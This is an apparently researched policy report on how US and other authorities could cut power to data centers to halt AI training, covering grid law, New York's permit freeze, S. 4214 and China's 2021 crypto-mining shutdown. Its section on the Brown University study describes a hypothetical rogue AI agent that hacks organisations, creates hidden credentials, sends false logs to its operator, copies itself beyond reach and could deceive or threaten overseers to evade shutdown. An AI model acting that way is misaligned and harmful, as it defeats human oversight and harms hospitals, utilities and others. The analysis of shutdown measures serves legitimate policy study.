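The Department of Energy usually answered such requests within about a day. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that PJM applied for another order on October 11 and received it on October 12. The order took effect on October 13 and ran through October 16.

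The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, Click2Houston (2026) reported in January. That is about 18 times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, says backup generation ran in February, when the department issued three emergency orders for Florida. But in October the Congressional Research Service still described the extent of its use as unclear.

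### Who can disconnect a customer

Disconnecting a large data center is physically easy. It usually has its own substation, where the utility can open the circuit breakers within minutes, often from a distant control room. Finding someone with the legal authority to order the disconnection is harder.

| Who | Existing power | Obstacle to using it for an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | Disconnect a customer for unpaid bills, tampering or an electrical hazard | It must otherwise serve customers who pay |
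| Grid operator | Order utilities to cut demand to protect the grid | The grid must be in trouble |
| State utility commission | Set the rules for electricity service and decide complaints | It usually needs notice and a hearing, and its rules concern electricity, not computing |
| Energy Department, Section 202(c) | Order temporary changes to generation, delivery or transmission | The emergency must threaten the grid |
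| Energy Department, Section 215A | Order emergency measures to protect critical electric infrastructure | The president must first identify an attack or a similar threat to the grid |

In most states, a regulated utility has a duty to serve the paying customers in its territory, and training a dangerous model isn't among the listed reasons for disconnecting a customer. If a utility cut off a lab at an official's request, the lab could complain to the state commission, seek an injunction and claim damages.

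In a few places, the federal government sells the electricity itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation whose board the president appoints, supplies the Memphis city utility, which serves Colossus 1, the data center that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. The government would be dealing with its own corporation, though the authority would still have to respect its contracts.

A government lawyer could argue that Section 202(c) authorizes a disconnection, because it covers the "delivery" of electricity and its list of emergencies ends with "other causes". On this reading, a power over delivery includes stopping delivery to one customer, and an AI emergency is one of the other causes.

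The D.C. Circuit made this argument harder to make in September 2026, when it threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring. The court limited the department's authority to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response". An AI system attacking power plants could pose such a risk, but a lab training a model on power the grid can easily supply doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's list of the events behind the department's orders since 2000 includes no emergency caused by how a customer used its electricity.

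Congress added Section 215A in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The president must first identify in writing a "grid security emergency", which is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that threatens critical electric infrastructure. The energy secretary can then issue orders to the owners, operators and users of that infrastructure without notice or a hearing, and "users" might include a data center. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it.

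No president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency under Section 215A. The section would fit better if an AI system were hacking the grid, since it covers imminent danger as well as actual attacks. It would not cover a model that might become dangerous after another two months of training.

### Curtailment rules in Texas and beyond

Texas has gone furthest in requiring data centers to accept interruptions. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers that use at least 75 megawatts. If such a customer connects after December 31, 2025, its utility must have a way to curtail its power, including any necessary equipment, when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency cuts. The customer must also disclose its backup generators. In an emergency, ERCOT can have the utility direct the customer to run those generators or use less power.

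The Texas utility commission opened several proceedings in 2025 to write the detailed rules, including the standards for connecting large loads. How quickly and precisely a utility could reduce power to a particular site depends on those rules and on the equipment the utility installs.

For a halt, the shutoff equipment required by Texas's Senate Bill 6 may matter more than the conditions under which the law allows its use. The law doesn't let Texas cut off a lab because of what it is training, but a later law could allow that using the same switches. Older sites would have fewer of them, because the curtailment requirement doesn't apply to data centers that connected before 2026.

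PJM may be moving in the same direction. Scott's technology newsletter article *The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug* reports that from June 2027 PJM will cut off data centers of 50 megawatts or more during shortages, paying them and usually giving between 30 minutes' and a few days' notice. State legislators in the region had proposed that new data centers accept interruptible service, and technology companies objected, according to the AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk*. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, also wants cities to reserve the right to shut off a data center's electricity in a citywide emergency, such as a heat wave.

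### The Brown University study of a rogue AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examined whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The researchers concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They listed the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with the least precise and most costly.

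| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
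| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear authority |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system moves to computers abroad |

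Officials would reach the sixth step only if the others had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer refused to act for commercial or legal reasons, or was no longer able to. The AI system might also have turned the developer's monitoring against the developer, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could try to cause all these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

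They illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting AI agent in rented space at a shared data center, so the model's original developer cannot turn it off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments labeled as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

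The scenario is deliberately moderate in severity. If civilization were threatened, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a lesser emergency, they would be more likely to look for a lawful way to act, but electricity law is not designed for a customer whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

Finding the right building could also take time. Running a finished model requires far less computing than training one, so the agent could be in any of a large number of smaller, less visible sites. It might also be in more than one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power probably wouldn't work if the agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

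They consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies involved won't act, and a grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". But Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) warns that a court order might also come too late, because a rogue agent might copy itself while the authorities waited for one.

The study also criticizes current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism applies at least partly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government no clear power over a data center's owner or electric utility if a lab had lost control.

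### What happened when Virginia's data centers lost the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Three times since 2024, many of them have disconnected from the grid within moments of each other, without anyone ordering it.

On July 10, 2024, about 60 data centers dropped off the grid after faults on a high-voltage line, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The owners said their sites had switched to backup power in response to the disturbance, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Data Center Dynamics reports that the demand didn't return for hours, and that many sites need staff to switch them back by hand after several faults in quick succession. A similar event followed on February 17, 2025.

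The latest event, which was larger, began at 7:56 am on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. According to PJM, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup generation. The lost demand raised the grid's voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then left the grid too. The two drops total about 4.1 gigawatts, although press reports usually give 3.1. In a presentation a week later, PJM (2026) called the event the largest load transfer it had ever experienced.

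These events are the best available evidence of what would happen if a utility suddenly disconnected many data centers. Batteries power the computers briefly while diesel generators start, and the site can then run without the grid, as the Virginia sites did for hours in 2024.

Most of the sites in Virginia are ordinary cloud data centers, however, and an AI training site may have less protection. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint after an outage, so an owner may decide full backup isn't worth the money. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater data center in Atlanta has no on-site generation or battery systems for its AI chips because the local grid is reliable enough. If the utility opened a breaker there, training would stop at once.

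### How long diesel would last

A widely used industry standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. The time until the tanks are empty is

t = F / (r × L)

where F is the stored fuel in gallons, r is the fuel needed per megawatt-hour (roughly 70 gallons for a large diesel generator), and L is the site's demand in megawatts.

The lab in the earlier example still had its own site, with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, after all three of its cloud providers had dropped it. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a little over 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so this site would need about 220 megawatts. If it ran on diesel, it would burn about 370,000 gallons a day, or about 40 tanker trucks' worth.

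If the site stored enough diesel for two days at full power, the lab could make it last eight days by running a quarter of its chips. To run much longer than that, the lab would need deliveries. Finishing its 145-day training run on diesel would take about 6,000 truckloads. Officials would easily notice the trucks but would need legal authority to stop them.

### When the target is a company with a known address

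Colgan and colleagues studied an AI system that nobody controlled, and two days of backup power could be disastrous then. Two more days would matter little if a government wanted to stop a lab's training run that still had months to go.

The site would also be much easier to find. A frontier training cluster draws as much electricity as a city, and the local utility knows where it is. The lab might copy its latest checkpoint to another site before the generators ran out of fuel, but it would need a similar number of chips elsewhere.

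Courts would also be more useful against a lab than against a rogue AI agent, because a judge can hold a chief executive in contempt. If a lab ignored a court order to stop training, the judge could fine the company, jail its executives or send US marshals to the building.

A judge could probably also order the utility to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, and those orders can bind companies that have done nothing wrong. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The justices gave weight to the fact that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, as most electric companies are. The burden on the utility would be small because it could easily restore a lab's power later.

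The All Writs Act, however, only supports another lawful order. The government would first need a law that let it stop the training, and no US law clearly does. Private plaintiffs are seeking a halt without a new statute. According to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, four nonprofits asked a court in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two other companies, citing the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. If they won, the order would bind the labs, and the court would have little reason to involve a utility unless a lab disobeyed.

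### Data centers that make their own power

Some new data centers don't depend on a utility at all. Many developers would have to wait years for a grid connection, so they are building gas turbines or fuel cells on site. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports two counts from July 2026. The research firm Cleanview found 59 data centers that plan to generate some of their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Occam Edge, which analyzes infrastructure risks, counted 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

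Companies often build less capacity than they announce, and Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that much of the announced capacity won't materialize. Some sites also connect to the grid later, as Colossus 1 did after starting on mobile gas turbines. But if a site still relies mainly on its own generators, a utility can't shut it down, and the government would have to cut off the fuel or stop the generators.

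### Gas supply and generator permits

Gas is physically easier to cut off than diesel. A site can keep days of diesel in tanks, but most gas-fired sites take their fuel continuously from a pipeline and store little of it. If the pipeline company closed the valve, the turbines would soon stop. The site might still have backup diesel generators. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on its diesel generators for 24 hours while its gas turbines were down.

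Natural gas law is no more helpful than electricity law. An interstate pipeline generally can't stop serving a customer without permission from federal energy regulators. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the president allocate gas only during a severe shortage that endangers supplies for homes and other high-priority uses. The government could use this law to take gas from a data center in a freezing winter, but not because of what the data center was computing.

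Officials have more power before a site opens. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing as part of its Stargate work with OpenAI. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a delay of several years. The rejection works much like some states' refusals of new data centers, and it would have no effect on chips already running elsewhere.

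Generators also need air pollution permits, and a government could revoke a permit or sue over a violation. The Memphis case suggests this would be slow. The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes critics' accusations that Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus without permits. In July 2025, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The dispute didn't keep Colossus from operating, and Musk has since used turbines to power a second site.

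Limits on backup generators wouldn't help much either. Federal rules let emergency engines run for up to 50 hours a year in certain non-emergency situations but don't cap their use in an emergency. Under the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), when a generator runs under a Section 202(c) order, its emissions, fuel and hours don't count toward environmental limits, including yearly averages. So if the department used Section 202(c) to force a data center onto its own generators, the same order would relax the limits on how long they could run.

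A court might also consider the agency's motive. If an agency ignored a data center's turbines for two years and then shut them down the week its owner refused to stop training, the owner would call the pollution case a pretext. Judge Lin would not accept the Pentagon's stated reasons for its measures against Anthropic when the evidence pointed to another motive.

### What electricity would add

Cutting electricity could still be useful alongside other measures. In the example with three cloud providers, the lab kept 200,000 chips at its own site. If that site depended on the grid, the utility could cut its power without the cooperation of the lab, its cloud providers or Nvidia. The site could then run only on its backup fuel.

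A utility can cut power to a data center without knowing what the chips are doing. This is useful if the government wants the whole site off and doesn't trust the lab's account of what is running there. But the power cut would stop inference as well as training, which is a drawback if the government wants to stop only training.

The utility's meters could help verify a shutdown even if nobody cut the power. If a lab promised to shut down a 220-megawatt site, the site's electricity use should fall to a small fraction of that, and the utility would see within the hour whether it had. The utility couldn't distinguish training from inference using its meters, though, and it would miss anything that ran on the site's own generators, so inspectors would have to check those separately.

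All this requires a new law. Congress could let a court or a named official order a utility to disconnect a specified site. It could also protect the utility from lawsuits and forbid the site to run on its own generators while disconnected. Without the generator ban, the lab could lawfully keep training until its fuel ran out. China needed less preparation when it cut off electricity to cryptocurrency mines in 2021, partly because its largest grid companies are state-owned.

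### Hospitals, other tenants and the grid

Dozens of companies may keep their servers in one shared data center, called a colocation site, and the utility's breaker usually feeds all of them. If officials disconnected the building in the Brown scenario to stop one firm's AI agent, they could also take down a hospital's patient records or a bank's payment system.

The exemptions in the 2026 emergency orders wouldn't fully solve this problem. They were mainly for backup generators serving places such as hospitals and 911 call centers, but the servers a hospital depends on may be in a commercial data center many miles away. A utility has no list of what runs on each rack, so officials would have to get that information from the building's operator before the emergency.

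The operator could avoid most of the damage by switching off only the rooms or racks that the target rents, but that is the fourth step on the Brown ladder and requires the operator's cooperation or a court order. Cutting power to a campus that one lab uses only for training would be less of a problem, because few outsiders depend on it from minute to minute. If the site also serves a popular model, cutting its power would affect all of that model's users.

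Disconnecting several large sites at once could also disturb the grid. Henry, the chief engineer of the organization that oversees grid reliability in Texas, warns in *Large Load Risk* that a sudden, massive drop in demand can change frequency and voltage enough to affect stability. In the 2024 Virginia event, according to NERC, voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level and operators had to remove equipment from service to bring it down. The grid coped with that event. When about twice as much demand disappeared in July 2026, PJM reported a measurable change in frequency but no harm to the grid's reliability, according to Power Magazine.

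A planned cut should be safer than those accidents because the grid operator could reduce generation as it disconnected the sites one by one. That would take longer and involve more people, which could give a lab some warning. Reconnecting the sites would also need coordination, since several gigawatts of demand returning at once could strain the grid.

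## Refusing new data centers and grid connections: New York's 2026 freeze

No US law clearly lets officials cut off power to a lab's data center, but they can often stop a new one from opening, because it needs permits and usually a grid connection. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Her reasons had little to do with AI risk, and existing data centers kept running. Using this method for an AI halt would limit the computing that labs have a year or two later.

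### What the order pauses

The state legislature had passed a stricter measure on June 4, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop the state for a year from issuing permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul didn't act on the bill and instead signed Executive Order No. 62, which has a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

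Hochul told the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, which answers to her, to put applications on hold, so she didn't have to compel any company. The hold covers discretionary permits for building or expanding a data center, meaning permits where officials weigh a project's merits. These can include wetland, air and water permits. A project can go ahead if the department declared its application complete before July 14.

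The department still grants approvals, such as registrations, that are automatic once an applicant meets fixed conditions. Towns can still issue zoning and building permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that a project needing only local approval may escape the freeze, whatever its size.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutes. The research exemption would be a problem in an AI halt, because a lab could plausibly describe a building full of chips used only to train new models as a research facility.

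The threshold also allows large training runs. At the earlier estimate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, a site just under 50 megawatts could run about 45,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 10^26 operations, the Romney bill's threshold for a frontier model, in about 64 days. A site just under the legislature's 20-megawatt threshold would need about 160 days.

### Why Hochul did it, and for how long

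Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, strained water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. The total is about six times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, though developers often file requests for sites they never build.

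The freeze lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes an environmental review of the whole industry. Some press reports give the length as "up to a year". Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that Hochul has spoken of roughly one year but that the order has no fixed deadline. In related work on grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027, but neither step ends the freeze.

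Davis Wright Tremaine lists several grounds on which developers might sue. The governor may lack the authority to suspend permit processing, or may have created a new regulation without following the required procedure. Developers who have already spent heavily may have acquired a legal right to finish. No such lawsuit had become public by early December 2026.

### Trump's demand

President Trump called the freeze a "terrible decision" the next day and told the state to reverse it immediately. He described data centers as "LIQUID GOLD". Hochul refused within hours, saying New Yorkers deserved more than scraps, according to *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (Stan, 2026).

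Trump could do little to stop the freeze. Under the Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997), the federal government can't force state officials to carry out its policies. Congress could pass a law overriding state limits on data centers. Some of New York's permits also implement federal clean air and clean water law, which might give the federal government a little leverage.

On September 21, Hochul announced further requirements for data center developers and operators, covering transparency, safety and incident reporting (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). The legislature's bill was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). If she signed it, the threshold would drop to 20 megawatts for a year.

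### How a large data center gets connected

A developer first applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations could carry the new load, even if a major line failed. If they couldn't, the developer has to pay for upgrades, wait for them or accept less power. Next, the developer and the utility sign an agreement on costs, deposits and dates. The utility builds the substation and any new lines, tests them and turns on the power.

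| Step | Who can refuse or delay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The utility or grid operator can return an incomplete request | Usually weeks |
| Study | The grid operator may find too little room, and a long queue adds delay | About nine months in New York |
| Agreement | The utility can insist on deposits and upgrades; a state commission may have to approve the terms | Usually months |
| Permits, often sought at the same time | Towns and state environmental agencies can refuse | Varies widely; no fixed limit under New York's freeze |
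| Construction | Equipment makers may deliver late, and residents can contest a new line | From months to several years |

Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection* (2026) gives the nine-month figure and adds that the volume of requests may lengthen it.

Most utilities can delay a data center more easily than refuse it, because they have a duty to serve. Hochul's freeze applies to permits and doesn't close the grid queue. A developer can presumably continue the connection study while its environmental application is on hold, and so start building sooner once the freeze ends.

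### States decide what gets built, Washington sets transmission rules

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate sales to final customers, including most data centers. States also decide what developers may build and where. New York therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for holding up permits, whatever the limits on the governor's own power.

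Connecting a very large customer directly to the transmission grid falls between federal and state authority. FERC had never claimed authority over such connections for retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a national rule for them.

FERC proceeded region by region because it thought this would be faster. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. ERCOT in Texas isn't among them. Day Pitney's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to Six RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Integration* (2026) reports that FERC wants studies finished in 60 to 90 days and larger financial commitments from developers, to discourage speculative and duplicate requests. The orders leave construction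 decisions for large loads to the states. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders didn't by themselves change any operator's rules.

In October, FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest of the six, to curtail large loads that came without matching new power plants. FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

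The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on customers who can reduce their demand, requiring data centers to bring their own generation, and making costs clearer. As of early December, there is no final national rule.

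FERC describes the June orders as a way to get power to data centers faster, and it would have trouble using the same authority to keep AI labs off the grid. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination between customers, and a rule that refused connections based on what a customer computes would be open to the same objection FERC raised against PJM's plan.

According to Day Pitney, the June orders also emphasize equipment that lets operators disconnect a large load remotely. Like the shutoff equipment Texas requires, this equipment could help enforce a later halt.

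### The national version: S. 4214

On March 25, 2026, almost four months before Hochul's freeze, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national one. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law.

| | New York's order | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 50 megawatts or more, for any kind of computing | Sites of any size used for AI "at scale", and sites over 20 megawatts with high-power or liquid-cooled racks |
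| Projects already approved | Continue | Stop, even during construction |
| New chips in an existing building | Allowed if the work needs no discretionary permit | Probably banned as an upgrade |
| Models already running | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| What ends it | The state completes its review, or the governor withdraws the order | Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends the freeze |

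The bill doesn't define "at scale" or "upgrading". Its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones seems to count as upgrading. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one probably doesn't count, but an owner would want to be sure before doing it.

The freeze would have no set length. Before it could end, Congress would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before their release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. It would also have to ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that communities can reject them, and that they create union jobs without government subsidies. One of these laws would have to expressly end the freeze. A later Congress could also repeal the act.

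Sanders's reasons are closer than Hochul's to the reasons for an AI halt. His bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But the bill would not stop a lab from training on the chips it already has.

The bill's enforcement looks weak. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The government would presumably have to seek an injunction against a builder who kept building. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

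### How soon a freeze would affect computing

How long a freeze takes to have an effect depends mostly on how far a government lets approved projects proceed. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Tennessee Valley Authority approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, and the substation that delivers it went into service about six months later. That is probably near the minimum, because the builders had taken over an empty factory and many of the chips were already running on gas turbines when the approval came.

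A campus on empty land takes longer. OpenAI's leased site in Ohio, for example, should start operating in 2028, about two years after the lease, though a lease is only roughly comparable to a grid approval. If a government stopped granting approvals today, sites it had already approved would probably keep opening for six months to two years, and later phases of the largest campuses would probably keep opening for longer. Stopping chip deliveries would limit growth sooner.

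Existing data centers could also do more computing with the same power supply. If the lab in the earlier example replaced the chips at its own site with ones that did twice as much computing per watt, its 145-day training run would take about 73 days. The lab would need no new grid connection and probably none of the permits that New York has paused.

To stop growth sooner, a government would have to halt construction at approved sites, as S. 4214 would, or forbid utilities from supplying power to finished ones. Either step would hurt owners who had already spent billions of dollars and would have a stronger claim in court than a developer with an incomplete application. Hochul avoided most of that conflict by letting complete applications proceed.

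### Where the blocked projects went

Nobody has published figures on how many projects New York stopped or where they went. The freeze is less than five months old, and developers whose applications are on hold have no duty to announce their plans. Some of the 12 gigawatts may come from requests that developers also made in other states, so they would have no project to move.

Some projects may stay in New York in a different form. Davis Polk advised clients at an early stage to consider whether they could shrink below 50 megawatts or qualify for an exemption. A developer couldn't get under the threshold by dividing a campus on paper, because the order counts facilities on adjoining land together, but it could build smaller sites in separate towns.

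Moving to another state would be easier for a frontier lab. It can train a model in Ohio or Texas and serve New Yorkers from there, so a freeze in one state may not reduce the country's AI computing at all. A national freeze would prevent companies from building in those states but give them a reason to build abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance did when they trained models in Southeast Asia.

S. 4214 tries to prevent this with an export ban. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. American chipmakers would lose most of their foreign AI customers just as their domestic customers had to stop expanding. Foreign chipmakers that didn't depend on American technology could take some of those sales.

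A data center that is refused a grid connection could also generate its own power on site. New York's freeze covers some of these sites, because large gas turbines generally need air permits from the same department that Hochul told to stop processing applications. A government that only refused grid connections would miss them.

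## China's 2021 shutdown of cryptocurrency mining through the power grid

In June 2021, Chinese officials had power companies disconnect bitcoin mines in one province after another, shutting down computers that were already running. New York's freeze, by contrast, left running data centers alone. Most of China's mining stopped within about five weeks of a statement from Beijing. This is the largest known case of a government stopping computers by cutting off their electricity, although some miners were secretly operating again within months.

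Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. About every ten minutes, one miner wins, adds a block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The network's hash rate is the total number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap. In China, they used coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan during the rainy season.

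### From a meeting in Beijing to a national ban

| Date in 2021 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | A financial stability committee of the State Council | Called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading |
| May 25 | Inner Mongolia's planning commission | Announced supervision of possible mining sites, including data centers, cloud companies and internet cafes |
| By June 9 | Xinjiang's government | Told power plants in the Zhundong development zone to close the mines there |
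| June 9 | Qinghai's industry department | Closed all mining projects |
| June 12 | Yunnan's energy administration | Confirmed a clean-up of miners' power use by the end of June |
| June 18 | Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau | Ordered power companies to cut off miners |
| September 24 | The national planning agency and ten other central bodies | Published a ban on new mines and on supplying miners with power |

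The May statement came out of a meeting about financial risk. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) describes the provincial orders that followed as a direct result of the statement. The mines that closed in Xinjiang had reportedly been using a combined 1.9 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Inner Mongolia had already announced in March that it would close its mines, after missing its energy-saving targets.

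The national notice came three months after the main power cuts. It forbade power companies to supply miners and barred financial support for new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It also labelled mining an industry "to be eliminated". Existing mines were supposed to close on a timetable, but many had already been without power since June.

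### Sichuan's 26 companies

Ye and Feng describe the Sichuan order in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, using a copy that the South China Morning Post obtained and verified. The Sichuan Energy Bureau and the provincial branch of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, issued the order on Friday, June 18. They told the Sichuan branch of State Grid, the world's largest electric utility, to close 26 companies by Sunday. The planning officials would supervise, track electricity use and provide daily reports.

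State Grid had identified the 26 companies itself, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. The companies were spread over 15 counties with plentiful hydropower. Electricity suppliers also had to check their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report by June 25. They had to enforce the order "without any discount".

China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) describes the 26 projects as suspected miners that officials would close once they had confirmed this, whereas Ye and Feng report an unconditional deadline. The power went off in the early hours of Sunday, which left officials little time to check.

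State Grid could not cut power to every mine. The Block reports that some hydropower in Sichuan bypassed its grid, so the order also had to cover the power stations. *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021), an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press, adds that working groups checked that sites had closed and the machines had been removed.

Miners lost Sichuan as a mining location in June 2021, when they would usually have been relying on it. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that miners moved their machines there from Xinjiang every rainy season. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%. A miner who lost power in Xinjiang on June 9 would normally have gone to Sichuan next.

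### How much computing stopped

Nobody has to ask miners how much computing they do in total, because anyone can work it out from the ledger. Bitcoin's software sets the difficulty of the puzzle, and the ledger records when each block arrived. The hash rate H is roughly

H = D × 2³² / t

where D is the difficulty and t is the average time between blocks in seconds. If machines disappear while the difficulty stays the same, blocks arrive more slowly. A 38% loss of computing stretches the average gap from 10 minutes to about 16.

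Bitcoin's global hashrate, the total computing power used to mine it, fell 38% in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). It reached its low of 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27 and took just under six months to recover almost to its level before the ban, reaching 193.64 EH/s on December 21, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The June 27 figure probably exaggerates the drop, since luck affects how many blocks miners find in one day.

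The Cambridge researchers couldn't tell from the world total where the machines were, so they got data from several mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards.

| Period | China's share of bitcoin mining, by Cambridge's estimate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
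| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Many of the machines went abroad. Between April and August 2021, the US share of global Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Fortune (2021) reported that a vice president of BIT Mining said around the start of September that Chinese miners might already be restarting their machines overseas. Kazakhstan soon had power shortages of its own and began cracking down on unregistered miners.

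### How far to trust the Cambridge figures

The weak point in the data is the use of internet addresses to infer miners' countries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* page explains that the mining pools sort their members by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and report the totals for each country. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany is counted in Germany. The participating pools also covered only 32% to 38% of the world's mining, and most of them were once headquartered in China.

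The researchers doubt that Chinese mining fell to zero and then returned to 22% of the world's total within a month, because nobody could find or build that many hidden sites so quickly. They think many miners carried on, hid behind foreign servers over the summer and grew more confident later. Their data fit this explanation. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9.2% of the world's mining, although the researchers knew of little or none in either country. By January 2022, after China had reappeared in the data, their combined share had fallen to 5%.

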